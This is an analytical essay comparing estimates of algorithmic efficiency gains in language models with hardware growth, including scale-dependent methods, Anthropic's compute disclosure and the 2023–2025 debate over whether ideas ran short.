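Much of this spread is to be expected when comparing few models over short periods. If a model uses 20 times less compute to match one released six months earlier, the annual rate is 20 × 20, or 400×. If it uses 1.4 times less, the annual rate is about 2×. The rate will also look misleadingly high if the first model to reach a capability was unusually inefficient, because even an ordinary successor will need much less compute.

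Errors in the capability scores add to the problem. With k at 0.168, two models that differ by 0.1 units are about a factor of 1.8 apart in compute. Treating them as equally capable in a six-month comparison would change the annual rate by a factor of more than 3. The regression is less sensitive to such errors because it uses many models at once, but its result depends on k.

### Catching up and moving ahead

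These direct checks measure how little compute later developers need to match an existing capability. The regression comes closer to measuring how much capability better methods add at the frontier.

Catching up to an existing model can be faster than advancing the frontier because the later developer can distill the earlier model, may know something about how it works, and at least knows that the goal is achievable. Progress at the frontier is also harder to measure. Measuring it requires knowing how much compute the methods of 2023 would have needed to match the best model of 2025, and nobody carried out that training run.

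The fastest well-known estimate of catch-up progress comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. The analysis combines Epoch AI's training compute estimates with scores from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. For each five-point level on the index, it fits a line through the models that reached that level with less compute than any earlier model.

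On the median line, the compute needed to match an old capability falls 16× a year, halving about every three months. An average using weights the author chose by judgment gives 57×, rounded to 60× in the title. The individual lines range from 2× to about 30,000× a year. The highest rate comes from taking a fitted line that drops roughly 300-fold in less than seven months of 2025 and extending it to a full year.

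One critic objected that the result depended on two models, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and xAI's Grok 3. Many people believe that both companies used enormous compute to make up for inefficient methods, so almost any later model would look far more efficient. When the author repeated the analysis without the two models, the weighted average fell from 57× to 44×, while the median stayed at 16×. The critic accepted that they weren't the main driver of the result, but pointed out that removing only two data points had still changed the average a good deal.

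The critic's other objections are harder to answer. Developers may tune later models more closely to popular benchmarks, and test questions may leak into their training data. Later models are also more likely to reason at length, which replaces some training compute with inference compute. A measure that counts only training compute will overstate the saving if the total compute needed to get an answer has not fallen as much.

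The two sides ended up fairly close. MIRI's author, taking other evidence into account, expected catch-up progress of about 20× over the following year, with an 80% range of 2× to 200×. The critic's own forecast for one high level of the index implied a fall of about 13×, though the critic thought even this would overstate true catch-up progress. Both put catch-up progress well above the older figure of 3×.

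The frontier rate is more relevant for a comparison with hardware, because copying last year's best model with a twentieth of the compute doesn't make the next model 20 times as efficient.

### What falling prices add

Researchers can estimate efficiency from prices without knowing anyone's training compute. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes an estimate from *Price of Progress*, a 2025 paper by Hans Gundlach and colleagues that measures how fast the price of using a model of a given quality falls. Part of any price cut may come from thinner profit margins, so they focused on open models, which competing companies can offer. They then divided out the falling price of hardware. For example, if the price fell 4× in a year while computation became 1.3× cheaper, better methods would account for the remaining 4 / 1.3 ≈ 3.1×. They actually found an improvement of about 3× a year.

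This is close to the 2.8× for language pretraining, but the agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because prices depend on the cost of running a model, whereas the pretraining estimate is about training one. The essay argues that distillation explains most of the price decline. As the largest models improve, so do the small ones that learn from them, and customers can get the quality of an earlier large model from a much smaller one. If so, falling prices mostly reflect small models catching up with earlier large ones.

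The same essay compares two models whose training costs are known. OpenAI trained GPT-2 in 2019 for about $43,000. In 2026 nanochat, a small open training project by Andrej Karpathy, matched it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks for $73, roughly 600 times less. The essay guesses that cheaper hardware contributed 6×, better learning algorithms 5×, software that makes fuller use of the chips 2.5×, and better data 8×.

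Only the algorithms and data reduce the FLOP required. Together they account for a 40× reduction in seven years, or 1.7× a year, the same as the old image-recognition result. This is much slower than 6× a year, but the split between these and the other factors is a guess. GPT-2 is also tiny by today's standards, and Gundlach and colleagues' separate work on scale-dependent methods suggests that small models gain least from newer methods.

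The 2.5× for better use of chips also raises the problem of double counting. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed in 2025 that algorithmic progress had reached about 4× a year. He described "compute multipliers", most of them small (about 1.2×), some medium (2×) and a few very large (10×). *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests that some of these may also be counted in the figures for hardware.

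Its example is a company whose chips run at 60% of their peak speed during training. When the company buys more chips, the connections between them become a bottleneck, and the chips run at only 40% of peak. Engineers then bring this back to 60%, a real 1.5× improvement. An outsider who multiplies the larger number of chips by the usual 60% has already included that improvement, so adding it to algorithmic progress would count it twice.

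### What Anthropic disclosed about training compute

All the regressions depend on estimates of training compute, and in December 2026 Anthropic said that the public estimates for its models were generally too high. Most of that year's Claude models were trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, and Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that some of these set new performance records. Kaplan attributed this to rapid algorithmic progress.

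Kaplan thinks algorithmic progress has been the main source of growth in model capabilities over the past few years, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a detailed Chinese account of his article. He thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without any single training run exceeding 10^26 FLOP. He also calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, since experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all need it.

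One outside estimate shows how large the errors could be. Vladimir Nesov, commenting on backslashN's post, had guessed that Anthropic's Opus 4 models took about 3 × 10^26 FLOP. After the disclosure, he considered a figure about four times lower. The hardware this implied fell only by half, from about 50,000 H100s to 25,000, because he now assumed Anthropic had used a more precise number format, in which chips perform fewer operations per second. Nesov also noted that "most" allows exceptions, and he still thinks the largest Claude models probably exceeded 10^26 FLOP.

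An error like this affects estimates of algorithmic progress. In the regression above, the growth in capability and the value of k together fix the growth in effective compute at e^(0.55 / 0.168), or about 26× a year. That figure is the product of growth in training compute and growth in algorithmic efficiency, so if training compute grew more slowly than outsiders thought, efficiency must have grown faster.

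But the growth rate is wrong only if the error changed over time. The table shows two hypothetical frontier models released two years apart, with growth in effective compute held at 26× a year.

| Case | Compute of 2024 model (FLOP) | Compute of 2026 model (FLOP) | Growth in training compute per year | Growth in efficiency per year | Algorithmic share of progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside estimates are correct | 10^25 | 2 × 10^26 | 4.5× | 5.9× | 54% |
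| Only the 2026 estimate is 4 times too high | 10^25 | 5 × 10^25 | 2.2× | 12× | 75% |
| Both estimates are 4 times too high | 2.5 × 10^24 | 5 × 10^25 | 4.5× | 5.9× | 54% |

In the second case, outsiders credited hardware with gains that came from methods, and correcting the mistake doubles the estimated annual rate of algorithmic progress. In the third, every model used a quarter of the compute that outsiders assumed, but compute grew as fast as they thought, so the estimated rate of algorithmic progress doesn't change.

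Anthropic has not published each model's compute, so outsiders can't tell which case is closer to the truth. The word "dominated" favors the second, since it fits a share of 75% better than one of 54%. So does Epoch AI's observation in early 2026 that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute.

The correction may not apply to the whole industry, however. Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, made similar statements the same day. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), he added that Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, though it can't see their data. If that is right, OpenAI or Google may have needed considerably more compute to reach the same capability.

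The disclosure also has little direct bearing on the sixfold estimate. The estimate uses data that end in November 2025, before any of the models that Kaplan and McCandlish described. Its value of k comes from Llama models, whose training compute Meta made public.

Anthropic's motives are mixed. It made the claim while arguing that regulators should not rely on a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, and it has proposed lowering the threshold to 10^25. McCandlish acknowledged that the lower threshold might affect Anthropic more than most other developers, so the claim isn't obviously self-serving, although it makes the company's researchers look good.

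### The estimates beside hardware growth

None of the estimates fully captures post-training, where much recent research has gone, because too few developers publish how much compute they spend on it. In one comparison that Epoch AI cites, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025, took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 but does far better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, which implies modest gains of 2× to 5× a year. The author's best guess with post-training included is higher, at about 10× a year, with an 80% range of 2× to 50×.

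That guess leads to odd conclusions over longer periods. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from the end of 2024, came out almost six years apart. At 10× a year, DeepSeek-V3's methods would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2's. At 6× the factor would be nearly 50,000, and at 3× about 700. Epoch AI doubts that changes in model design alone could explain a factor of a million, and thinks better data and scale-dependent methods explain much of the measured gain. Progress may also have been slower in the earlier years, as the ECI trend suggests.

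AI companies could settle much of this by training otherwise identical models with and without a new method. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, guesses that the companies already measure their progress every few months, and asks them to publish the data. These figures would be especially useful for 2026, when OpenAI's pretraining loss began falling about seven times faster, according to Cotra and Denain. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up the company's research, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

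For now, the central estimates of recent frontier progress are higher than the growth rates of both the world's chip stock and OpenAI's computing capacity, but their ranges are wide enough that hardware could be growing faster. The table uses OpenAI's capacity as the benchmark because it is growing faster than the world's chip stock, at roughly 4× a year.

| Estimate | Years covered | What it measures | Growth per year | Compared with hardware growth of 4× |
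|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | 2012–2019 | Matching one image-recognition score | 1.7× | Slower |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 2012–2023 | Language pretraining | 2.8× (1.8–5.3×) | Probably slower |
| Gundlach and colleagues, from prices | To 2025 | Cost of running a model of given quality | About 3× | Slower |
| Amodei's guess | 2025 | Methods, perhaps with some hardware gains | About 4× | Equal |
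| Ho and colleagues, frontier of capability | To 2025 | Training compute for a given capability | 6× (1–50×) | Probably faster |
| Ho and colleagues, best methods | To 2025 | Training compute for a given capability | 9× (3–40×) | Probably faster |
| Epoch AI's best guess | Early 2026 | Training compute, including post-training | 10× (2–50×) | Probably faster |
| MIRI | 2023–2025 | Catching up with existing models | 16–60× | Faster, but not a frontier rate |

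## Whether algorithmic gains depend on ever more hardware

Comparing a sixfold yearly gain from algorithms with fourfold growth in hardware assumes that the two contribute separately. If they do, algorithms would keep improving at the same rate even if training runs stopped getting bigger. Hans Gundlach and colleagues tested this assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, first released in November 2025. They concluded that most of the measured progress came from two changes that help small models little and large models a great deal, so developers would have seen far less progress if training runs had not kept growing.

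The researchers wanted to know which algorithmic innovations add up to the 22,000-fold gain in training efficiency that *Algorithmic progress in language models* estimates for 2012 to 2023.

### Small gains in small models

The researchers started with a small Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. Their model had 3.6 million parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. They replaced one modern component at a time with an older alternative and measured how much more compute the altered model needed to reach the same loss.

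| Modern component | Older alternative | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|
| Rescaling the numbers before each layer | Rescaling them after each layer | 1.87× |
| AdamW, a rule for adjusting parameters | Plain gradient descent with momentum | 1.67× (1.87× in the first version) |
| Rotary encoding of word positions | Sinusoidal encoding | 1.44× |
| SwiGLU activation function | GeLU | 1.17× |
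| Cosine schedule for the size of adjustments | Earlier schedules | Under 1.05× |

Multiplying such gains together exaggerates their combined effect. When the researchers reverted four components at once, they measured a 1.33× loss of efficiency, compared with the roughly 3.5× expected from the separate gains. They suggest that the parts of a design suit one another, so an old component performs worse in a modern design than it did in its original one.

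Some innovations are hard to test in such a small model, so the researchers relied on published results instead. One is the mixture-of-experts design, which divides a model into many sub-networks and uses only a few for each token. They credited it with a gain of at most 2×. The innovations they tested accounted for less than 10× in total, and those they took from other studies accounted for less than another 10×. That left a factor of at least 220 unexplained.

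### Two changes that matter more at scale

They then compared designs across a range of sizes. The older design was the LSTM (long short-term memory network), which reads text one token at a time and carries a memory forward. A Transformer processes all the tokens in a passage at once. They trained models of both kinds with up to a few tens of millions of parameters, tuned each design separately, and fitted the best results to

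L − 1.9 = a × C^−α

Here L is the loss, C is training compute and a is a constant. The 1.9 is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because text is partly unpredictable. The exponent α measures how fast the rest of the loss falls as compute grows. It was 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the modern Transformer.

The Transformer's advantage widens as compute increases because its loss falls faster than the LSTM's. In the first version of the paper, the LSTM needed about 6 times as much compute as the Transformer at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as much at 3 × 10^16. The fitted exponents imply that every tenfold increase in the Transformer's compute multiplies its advantage by about 2.4 (10^(0.093/0.067 − 1)).

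The Transformer with four older components had an exponent of 0.089, close to the modern version's, so the researchers treat the later refinements as equally useful at every scale. This is reasonable within the range they tested, but if the small difference were real, it would double the modern version's advantage across seven more orders of magnitude.

The other scale-dependent change was a correction to how developers divide compute between model size and training text. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues recommended using most of any increase in compute to enlarge the model. With ten times the compute, a developer would make the model 5.4 times as big and use only 1.9 times as much text. In 2022, DeepMind showed through its work on a model called Chinchilla that the two should grow about equally, by roughly 3.2 times each. Gundlach and colleagues calculated from DeepMind's published formula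 that the correction saves very little compute at 10^20 FLOP but nearly a factor of ten at 2 × 10^23.

The paper's first version and its abstract for the 2026 ICML conference give a total gain of 6,930× by 2023, but a revision from November 2026 gives 3,360×. The revised figure leaves a factor of about 6.5 in the original 22,000× unexplained. Measured logarithmically, the share of the gain that depends on scale hardly changes, from 89% in the first version to 88% in the revision.

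### Rising efficiency without new ideas

Larger training runs can raise measured efficiency on their own, as a simplified example shows. Suppose that loss falls as C^−0.05 with an old method and C^−0.06 with a new one, where C = 1 is the compute at which the two perform equally well. These exponents are realistic, since *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) surveys earlier studies and lists several values close to 0.05. The exponents are lower than Gundlach's because they describe the whole loss, including the part that no model can remove.

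To match the new method at compute C, the old method needs an amount of compute C_old such that

C_old^−0.05 = C^−0.06, which gives C_old = C^1.2

The compute-equivalent gain is C_old / C, or C^0.2. If training compute grows 4× a year, it grows about a thousandfold every five years.

| Year | Training compute | Gain over the old method | Gain over the new method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^3 | 4× | 1× |
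| 5 | 10^6 | 16× | 1× |
| 10 | 10^9 | 63× | 1× |

Efficiency relative to the old method rises 4^0.2 ≈ 1.3× a year, even though nobody has had a new idea since year 0. Effective compute grows 5.3× a year, and the usual logarithmic accounting attributes 17% of that growth to algorithms and 83% to hardware. If the developer stopped enlarging its training runs, both contributions would fall to zero.

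The last column shows why the choice of baseline matters, since the same models improve steadily relative to the old method but not relative to the new one. Gundlach and colleagues make the same comparison for increasingly large mixture-of-experts Transformers. Their efficiency grows about 63% a year relative to LSTMs but stays at 2× relative to ordinary Transformers, which use all their parameters on every token, because the researchers assume that advantage is constant. Someone who measures only against LSTMs could therefore keep reporting exponential progress long after researchers had stopped finding algorithmic improvements.

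In the example, the compute savings also depend on which method's run is being matched. The old method needs 63 times as much compute to match a new-method run of 10^9, but the new method needs only 1/32 as much compute to match an old-method run of that size.

### How far to trust the extrapolation

The totals depend on extending the measured curves a long way. The LSTM experiments stopped below 10^17 FLOP, while the largest runs in the analysis are around 10^23. Epoch AI's Anson Ho, who led the study behind the 22,000× figure, calls this a heroic extrapolation. To test how much it matters, Gundlach and colleagues made the gap between the two exponents 25% larger or smaller while keeping the measured loss at 10^16 FLOP fixed, and the total ranged from 485× to 35,860×. They acknowledge that few researchers have studied how to scale LSTMs, so better tuning might narrow the gap.

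The original 2017 Transformers provide a rough check at a larger scale. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) compares the compute that they and rival translation systems needed for similar results. A small Transformer took 3.3 × 10^18 FLOP against 7.7 × 10^19 for a rival, and a larger one took 2.3 × 10^19 against 1.2 × 10^21. The paper puts the gain at 20× to 50×. Gundlach's curves imply a gain of about 91× at the Transformer's introduction, according to *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, a 2026 analysis by the research organisation Forethought. The estimates are reasonably close, given that the tasks differed and at least one rival was a group of convolutional networks rather than an LSTM.

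Sanderson and colleagues' own experiments are weaker evidence. They divided innovations into compute-independent methods, which help at every scale, and compute-dependent methods, which help mainly in large runs. They trained scaled-down versions of GPT-2 at two sizes. Three compute-independent methods together gave a gain of about 3.5×. Multi-query attention, a memory-saving method they classed as compute-dependent, hurt the smaller model and had roughly no net effect on the larger one. Josephson, one of the team, suggested in the essay *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (2025) that compute-dependent methods account for perhaps 99% of the historical cumulative gain.

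That figure comes from the literature, not the experiments. A critic replying to Josephson pointed out that multi-query attention was the only compute-dependent method the team tested. Its main purpose is to make trained models run more efficiently, which the team didn't measure. The experiments therefore confirm that a few methods help small models but provide almost no evidence about how gains change with scale. The critic added that researchers first demonstrated the Transformer, mixture-of-experts and multi-query attention in runs of only about 10^19 FLOP, so finding such methods may take much less hardware than exploiting them.

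Two larger studies provide better evidence that scale matters. For *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025), Tian, Chen and colleagues at Ant Group, a Chinese technology company, trained more than 300 models of up to 28 billion parameters. They found that the efficiency advantage of mixture-of-experts over ordinary Transformers grows with compute, and predicted that a well-chosen design would have an advantage of more than 7× at 10^22 FLOP. To check the formula behind this prediction, they trained a model that used only 0.85 billion of its 17.5 billion parameters for each token. It matched an ordinary 6.1-billion-parameter model trained on the same trillion tokens, with less than a seventh of the compute. If this holds generally, Gundlach's constant 2× is too low and the scale-dependent share of progress is even higher.

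In *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*, Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026) found that a newer method, adding layers to a model during training, saves more compute at larger scales. It reduced the compute needed by a factor of 1.55 at 10^20 FLOP and 1.8 at 1.2 × 10^21 FLOP. Their largest model's loss was close to the prediction, even though it used eight times as much compute as any model used to fit the curves. They project a reduction by a factor of 2.7 at 10^25 FLOP.

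This effect is much weaker than the Transformer's. If compute grows 4× a year, going from 1.2 × 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP takes about six and a half years. The gain would rise by half over that time, or about 6% a year, so a method can depend on scale without adding much to yearly progress.

### What the result leaves out

Ho largely accepts the argument, even though it weakens his own estimate. His formula assumed that algorithms improve steadily over time, regardless of how much compute a model uses. Compute and date rose together so closely that his method can't reliably separate their effects. One commenter on *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* defended the method because its data include models of similar size from different years, which should help to separate them.

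Ho's main reservation is about data. Developers have moved from raw web text to carefully filtered and often synthetic text, and they spend billions of dollars on data. Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on data quality, but they cite a study that claims a tenfold efficiency gain for one curated dataset, though most common web datasets in that study were within a factor of three of one another in efficiency. A tenfold gain would more than account for the gap between 3,360× and 22,000×. However, the 22,000× estimate is based on how well models predict text, and Steven Byrnes, who wrote *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, argues that better data improves benchmark scores much more than it improves prediction of a fixed set of text.

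Byrnes accepts most of Gundlach's conclusions but thinks "algorithmic progress" lumps together five different things.

| Kind of progress | Examples | Byrnes's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Core learning methods | Transformers, mixture-of-experts | The Transformer, then probably under 10× since 2018 |
| Handling longer texts | Attention that needs less memory | Probably very important, but hard to quantify |
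| Tuning software to particular hardware | FlashAttention, lower-precision arithmetic | Large gains over a crude starting point, but with a ceiling |
| Better data | Expert-written text, distillation | Important, but of unknown size |
| New kinds of training and use | Reinforcement learning, reasoning, tools | Important, but hard to express as efficiency |

Byrnes's guess of less than 10× since 2018 would mean gains of at most about 30% a year, far slower than hardware growth. But he says he is no expert, and his guess relies heavily on Gundlach's small experiments. One commenter listed more than a dozen techniques in recent Chinese models that those experiments didn't cover. A member of Gundlach's team replied that the paper covers progress only up to the first half of 2023, so it leaves out many of these techniques and the reinforcement learning behind today's reasoning models.

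Whether reinforcement learning also works better at larger scale is unclear. Forethought thinks it probably does, because a model has to solve a problem at least occasionally before training can reward the solution, and small models tend to stop improving sooner. But researchers have no clean measurement of how the gain from reinforcement learning changes with compute, though they have one for pretraining. Some methods may lose value at scale. Forethought cites a paper that found filtering training data helps small runs but hurts with enough compute.

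### Progress if training runs stopped growing

Forethought uses figures from the paper's first version to separate the gains available at a fixed scale from those that depended on increasing scale. From 2017 to 2025, measured efficiency rose 21,400× at the size of the largest runs, doubling about every 7 months. At a constant 10^18 FLOP, it would have risen only 155×, doubling about every 13 months, and almost all of that smaller gain comes from the switch to Transformers.

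It is uncertain from these figures how fast algorithms would improve if training compute stopped growing today. The simplest forecast is that the slower rate would continue, but Forethought points out that past progress is a poor guide if different methods become useful at different scales. Runs of 10^27 FLOP might benefit from methods that nobody could have recognised as useful at 10^20, and researchers may not have found most of them yet. Progress at a fixed but very large scale could therefore be slower or faster than the historical rate.

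Scale dependence also affects what regulation can achieve. If it is as strong as Gundlach's results suggest, capping the size of training runs would hold back algorithmic gains more than earlier estimates implied. Trying to slow algorithmic progress while letting runs grow would probably fail, because the advantage of an undiscovered method would increase with scale until even a crude version clearly beat the alternatives.

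### Whether research leads or lags

Over the long run, the answer depends on how to attribute gains that require both better methods and larger runs. Forethought's totals imply that efficiency grew about 3.5× a year at the size of the largest runs and 1.9× a year at a fixed 10^18 FLOP. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that frontier training compute grew 4.2× a year. On a logarithmic scale, the extra compute alone accounted for a little over half of the combined growth in compute and efficiency. Better methods at the fixed scale and the use of those methods in ever larger runs each accounted for a little under a quarter.

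If this last part of the gain is credited to research, algorithms improved 3.5× a year while training compute grew 4.2×, so research nearly kept pace. Crediting it to hardware changes those figures to 1.9× and 7.8×, which puts research far behind. Neither choice is more correct, because this part of the gain required both research and hardware. The revised paper's lower total would probably make this shared part smaller.

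The sixfold estimate for recent frontier models is less vulnerable. Like most such estimates, it assumes that extra compute adds the same amount of capability regardless of a developer's methods. Ho and colleagues lacked the data to test this. They found no sign in their Llama models that newer methods gain more from compute, but had too few models to rule it out. Even if recent models benefited as much from scale as Transformers did relative to LSTMs, the effect would be about 1.6× a year, or roughly a quarter of sixfold growth on a logarithmic scale. The true contribution is probably smaller, because nearly all recent models are Transformers.

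Scale dependence can also explain progress only while training runs are growing. Epoch AI observed that capabilities improved over the year to early 2026 without much growth in training compute, which suggests that the gains came from better data, post-training or new methods. Anthropic's disclosure of how little compute its 2026 models needed suggests the same, provided its earlier models didn't need much less.

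Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, conclude that simply multiplying compute by algorithmic efficiency gives the wrong picture. As an alternative, they suggest

capability = min(A, T) × T

where A is the level of algorithms and T is training compute. In this formula, research is ahead of hardware when A is larger than T. Better algorithms then add nothing until training runs grow, while doubling training compute quadruples capability. When T is larger than A, hardware is ahead. Doubling compute then only doubles capability, but every improvement in algorithms pays off immediately. The formula is too crude to measure which side is ahead today, but progress without much growth in training compute is possible only in the second case.

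In both the formula and Gundlach's experiments, the benefit of scale-dependent methods depends on the compute in a single training run. A developer that adds chips without enlarging its largest run therefore gets no extra benefit from those methods. The new chips can improve its algorithms only if its researchers use them for experiments that lead to better methods.

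## Whether ideas ran short between 2023 and 2025

By late 2025, some well-known researchers thought AI companies had more chips than ideas worth testing on them. OpenAI's computing capacity grew about 17× in the two years to the end of 2025, yet pretraining seemed to be producing models hardly better than GPT-4, which had come out in March 2023. This is the strongest historical case that hardware outran research, but outsiders could do little to check it until OpenAI and Anthropic published their models' pretraining losses in November and December 2026.

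### The case that scaling had run its course

In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Ilya Sutskever, a co-author of AlexNet and former chief scientist of OpenAI, called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling. He expected another age of research from 2026, give or take a few years (*Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview*, 2025).

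In the interview *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research* (2025), Sutskever says pretraining showed companies that more data, more compute and a bigger network reliably produced a better model. Spending on scale was therefore less risky than spending on research that might fail. Everyone began doing the same thing, and he says there are now "more companies than ideas". But the supply of text is finite, and he doubts that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform AI. He also thinks good ideas don't need the largest computers, since AlexNet was trained on two graphics chips and no experiment behind the Transformer used more than 64.

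In his essay *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord stressed how much compute scaling requires. If loss falls as C^−0.05, where C is training compute, then halving the loss takes 2^(1/0.05) = 2^20 (about a million) times as much compute. The smooth curves that made companies confident in scaling are therefore also evidence that each extra chip adds little.

To show that hardware outran research, the argument needs four claims to be true:

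1. Developers had far more hardware in 2025 than in 2023.
2. Larger pretraining runs had stopped producing much better models.
3. No other use of the hardware made up for this.
4. Developers lacked ideas, rather than time, data or enough chips in one place.

The growth in hardware is well documented, so the dispute is about the other three. Sutskever doesn't go as far as the third. He later clarified that current methods would keep bringing improvements but that something important would still be missing (The Decoder, 2025). He thinks they lack the ability to generalise as people do, from few examples to unfamiliar problems.

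### OpenAI's flat years

OpenAI's record seems at first to match Sutskever's account. Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to the losses of OpenAI's released models since GPT-3.5. In their fit, loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterward. According to the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, there was little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later, and improvement picked up again with GPT-5.3.

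The table combines OpenAI's losses with capability scores from the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, as 机器之心 reports them. The last column converts each loss into the probability the model typically gave to the correct next token (the geometric mean, or e^−loss).

| Model | Released | Pretraining loss | AECI | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
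| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.904 | 127 | 40.5% |
| o1 | December 2024 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 40.5% |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 | 137 | 41.6% |
| o3 | April 2025 | 0.902 | 149 | 40.6% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 0.761 | 176.4 | 46.7% |
| Unreleased model | (November 2026) | 0.732 | Not published | 48.1% |

In February 2025 OpenAI already had a model, GPT-4.5, with a clearly lower loss than GPT-4o, but the company didn't build its next products on it. According to Don't Worry About the Vase, the 2026 model GPT-5.5 has about the same loss as GPT-4.5. The first part of the 2026 improvement therefore only brought OpenAI's main models to a loss the company had reached a year earlier.

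Measured from GPT-4.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra, the acceleration is smaller. Loss fell by 0.115 in 21 months, or 0.066 a year, which is three times the earlier rate rather than seven times, although nearly all of the fall came in 2026.

### Whether GPT-4.5 failed

Many people took GPT-4.5 as proof that larger training runs were no longer worthwhile. It was OpenAI's largest model at the time, and outsiders commonly estimated that it used about ten times as much training compute as GPT-4. OpenAI charged developers $75 per million input tokens, 30 times the price of GPT-4o, and withdrew the model from its API within five months of its release.

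Its capability score was nevertheless about what past experience would predict. Ho and colleagues' estimates, from the study behind the ECI, provide a rough conversion between compute and score:

- On their scale GPT-5 is about 0.55 units above GPT-4.5. The ECI puts GPT-5 at 150 and the AECI puts GPT-4.5 at 137, so one unit is worth about 24 points.
- Tenfold more compute adds 0.168 × ln 10 ≈ 0.39 units, or about 9 points.

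GPT-4.5 scored 10 points above GPT-4o. If it used about ten times the compute, scaling improved performance roughly as much as before. The comparison is imprecise because GPT-4o may have benefited from better methods than GPT-4 and the two indices aren't identical. But the score is not evidence that larger training runs had stopped producing better models.

When GPT-4.5 came out, a tenfold larger pretraining run was still worth about 10 points, but OpenAI had found a cheaper way to gain 15 to 22. Its o1 model had already scored 142.5 without any reduction in loss, and o3 scored 149 two months after GPT-4.5's release.

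### What filled the gap

OpenAI had used reinforcement learning to train o1 and o3 to reason. In this kind of training, a model attempts a problem many times, a program checks the answers, and the steps that led to correct answers become more likely. Models trained this way learn to write out long chains of reasoning, check their own work and try another approach when one fails. According to *Introducing o3 and o4-mini*, OpenAI also trained o3 to decide when to use tools such as web search, and the model usually still answered in under a minute.

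Anthropic's models also improved without predicting text any better. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, released between June 2024 and February 2025, all had a loss of 0.279 on Anthropic's own test, but their scores rose from 130 to 132.9 and then 140.5. Raschka's simple explanation is that pretraining gives a model knowledge, post-training lets the model access that knowledge, and the surrounding software lets it apply the knowledge to tasks.

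Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* looked for a change in the pace of AI progress across the industry. Progress sped up on three of its four measures around the time reasoning models arrived. It did not speed up on the fourth, which is based on WeirdML, a set of unusual programming tasks that allows only five attempts and no outside tools. Recent reinforcement learning hasn't concentrated on tasks of that kind, so the result gives some support to Sutskever's complaint that models improve most at what companies train them for.

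### How large the gain from reasoning was

The conversion of 9 points for each tenfold increase in compute gives a rough size for the gain:

| Change | Points gained | Equivalent increase in training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 to 3.7 Sonnet | 10.5 | About 15× |
| GPT-4o to o1 | 15.5 | About 50× |
| GPT-4o to o3 | 22 | More than 200× |

These figures depend heavily on the conversion. Across Ho and colleagues' three estimates of what compute adds, the gain from GPT-4o to o1 could be from about 25× to about 240×. The figures also include every other improvement in post-training as part of the gain from reasoning, and they leave out the extra compute that a reasoning model uses on each answer. Benchmarks contain many mathematics and programming problems, where reasoning helps most. In 2025, Epoch AI estimated a smaller gain of around tenfold on mathematics, science and programming questions.

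Even a tenfold gain would take researchers more than two years at the 2.8× a year that Ho and colleagues (2024) measured for language pretraining. In 2024, during the supposed shortage of ideas, researchers achieved a gain of that size with essentially one idea.

### Why GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5

GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 13 points higher than GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI judged that it had probably taken less compute to train. Epoch AI's explanation is that reinforcement learning on a smaller model brought more capability for the money, and that OpenAI wasn't ready to apply it at the scale of GPT-4.5 in time.

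A smaller model was attractive because it could make more attempts at problems during reinforcement learning with the same compute. Generating a token takes about 2 FLOP for each parameter in use. A model that uses 100 billion parameters therefore needs about 2 × 10^15 FLOP to write a 10,000-token attempt, so 10^25 FLOP is enough for five billion attempts. A model five times as large could make only one billion. The larger model may learn more from each attempt, but it also needs five times as much compute to answer customers' questions that take thousands of tokens of reasoning.

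OpenAI's capacity was growing about fourfold a year at the time, so a general lack of chips doesn't explain the choice. The company had a better use for its chips than another very large pretraining run. This is consistent with research having changed how the hardware was used, rather than a shortage of ideas having left it idle.

### A single windfall or a continuing source of progress

Reasoning might still have been a one-time gain that only postponed the shortage of ideas. A forum commenter on *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* argues that the speed-up came from quickly scaling reinforcement learning up to the level of pretraining, which can happen only once.

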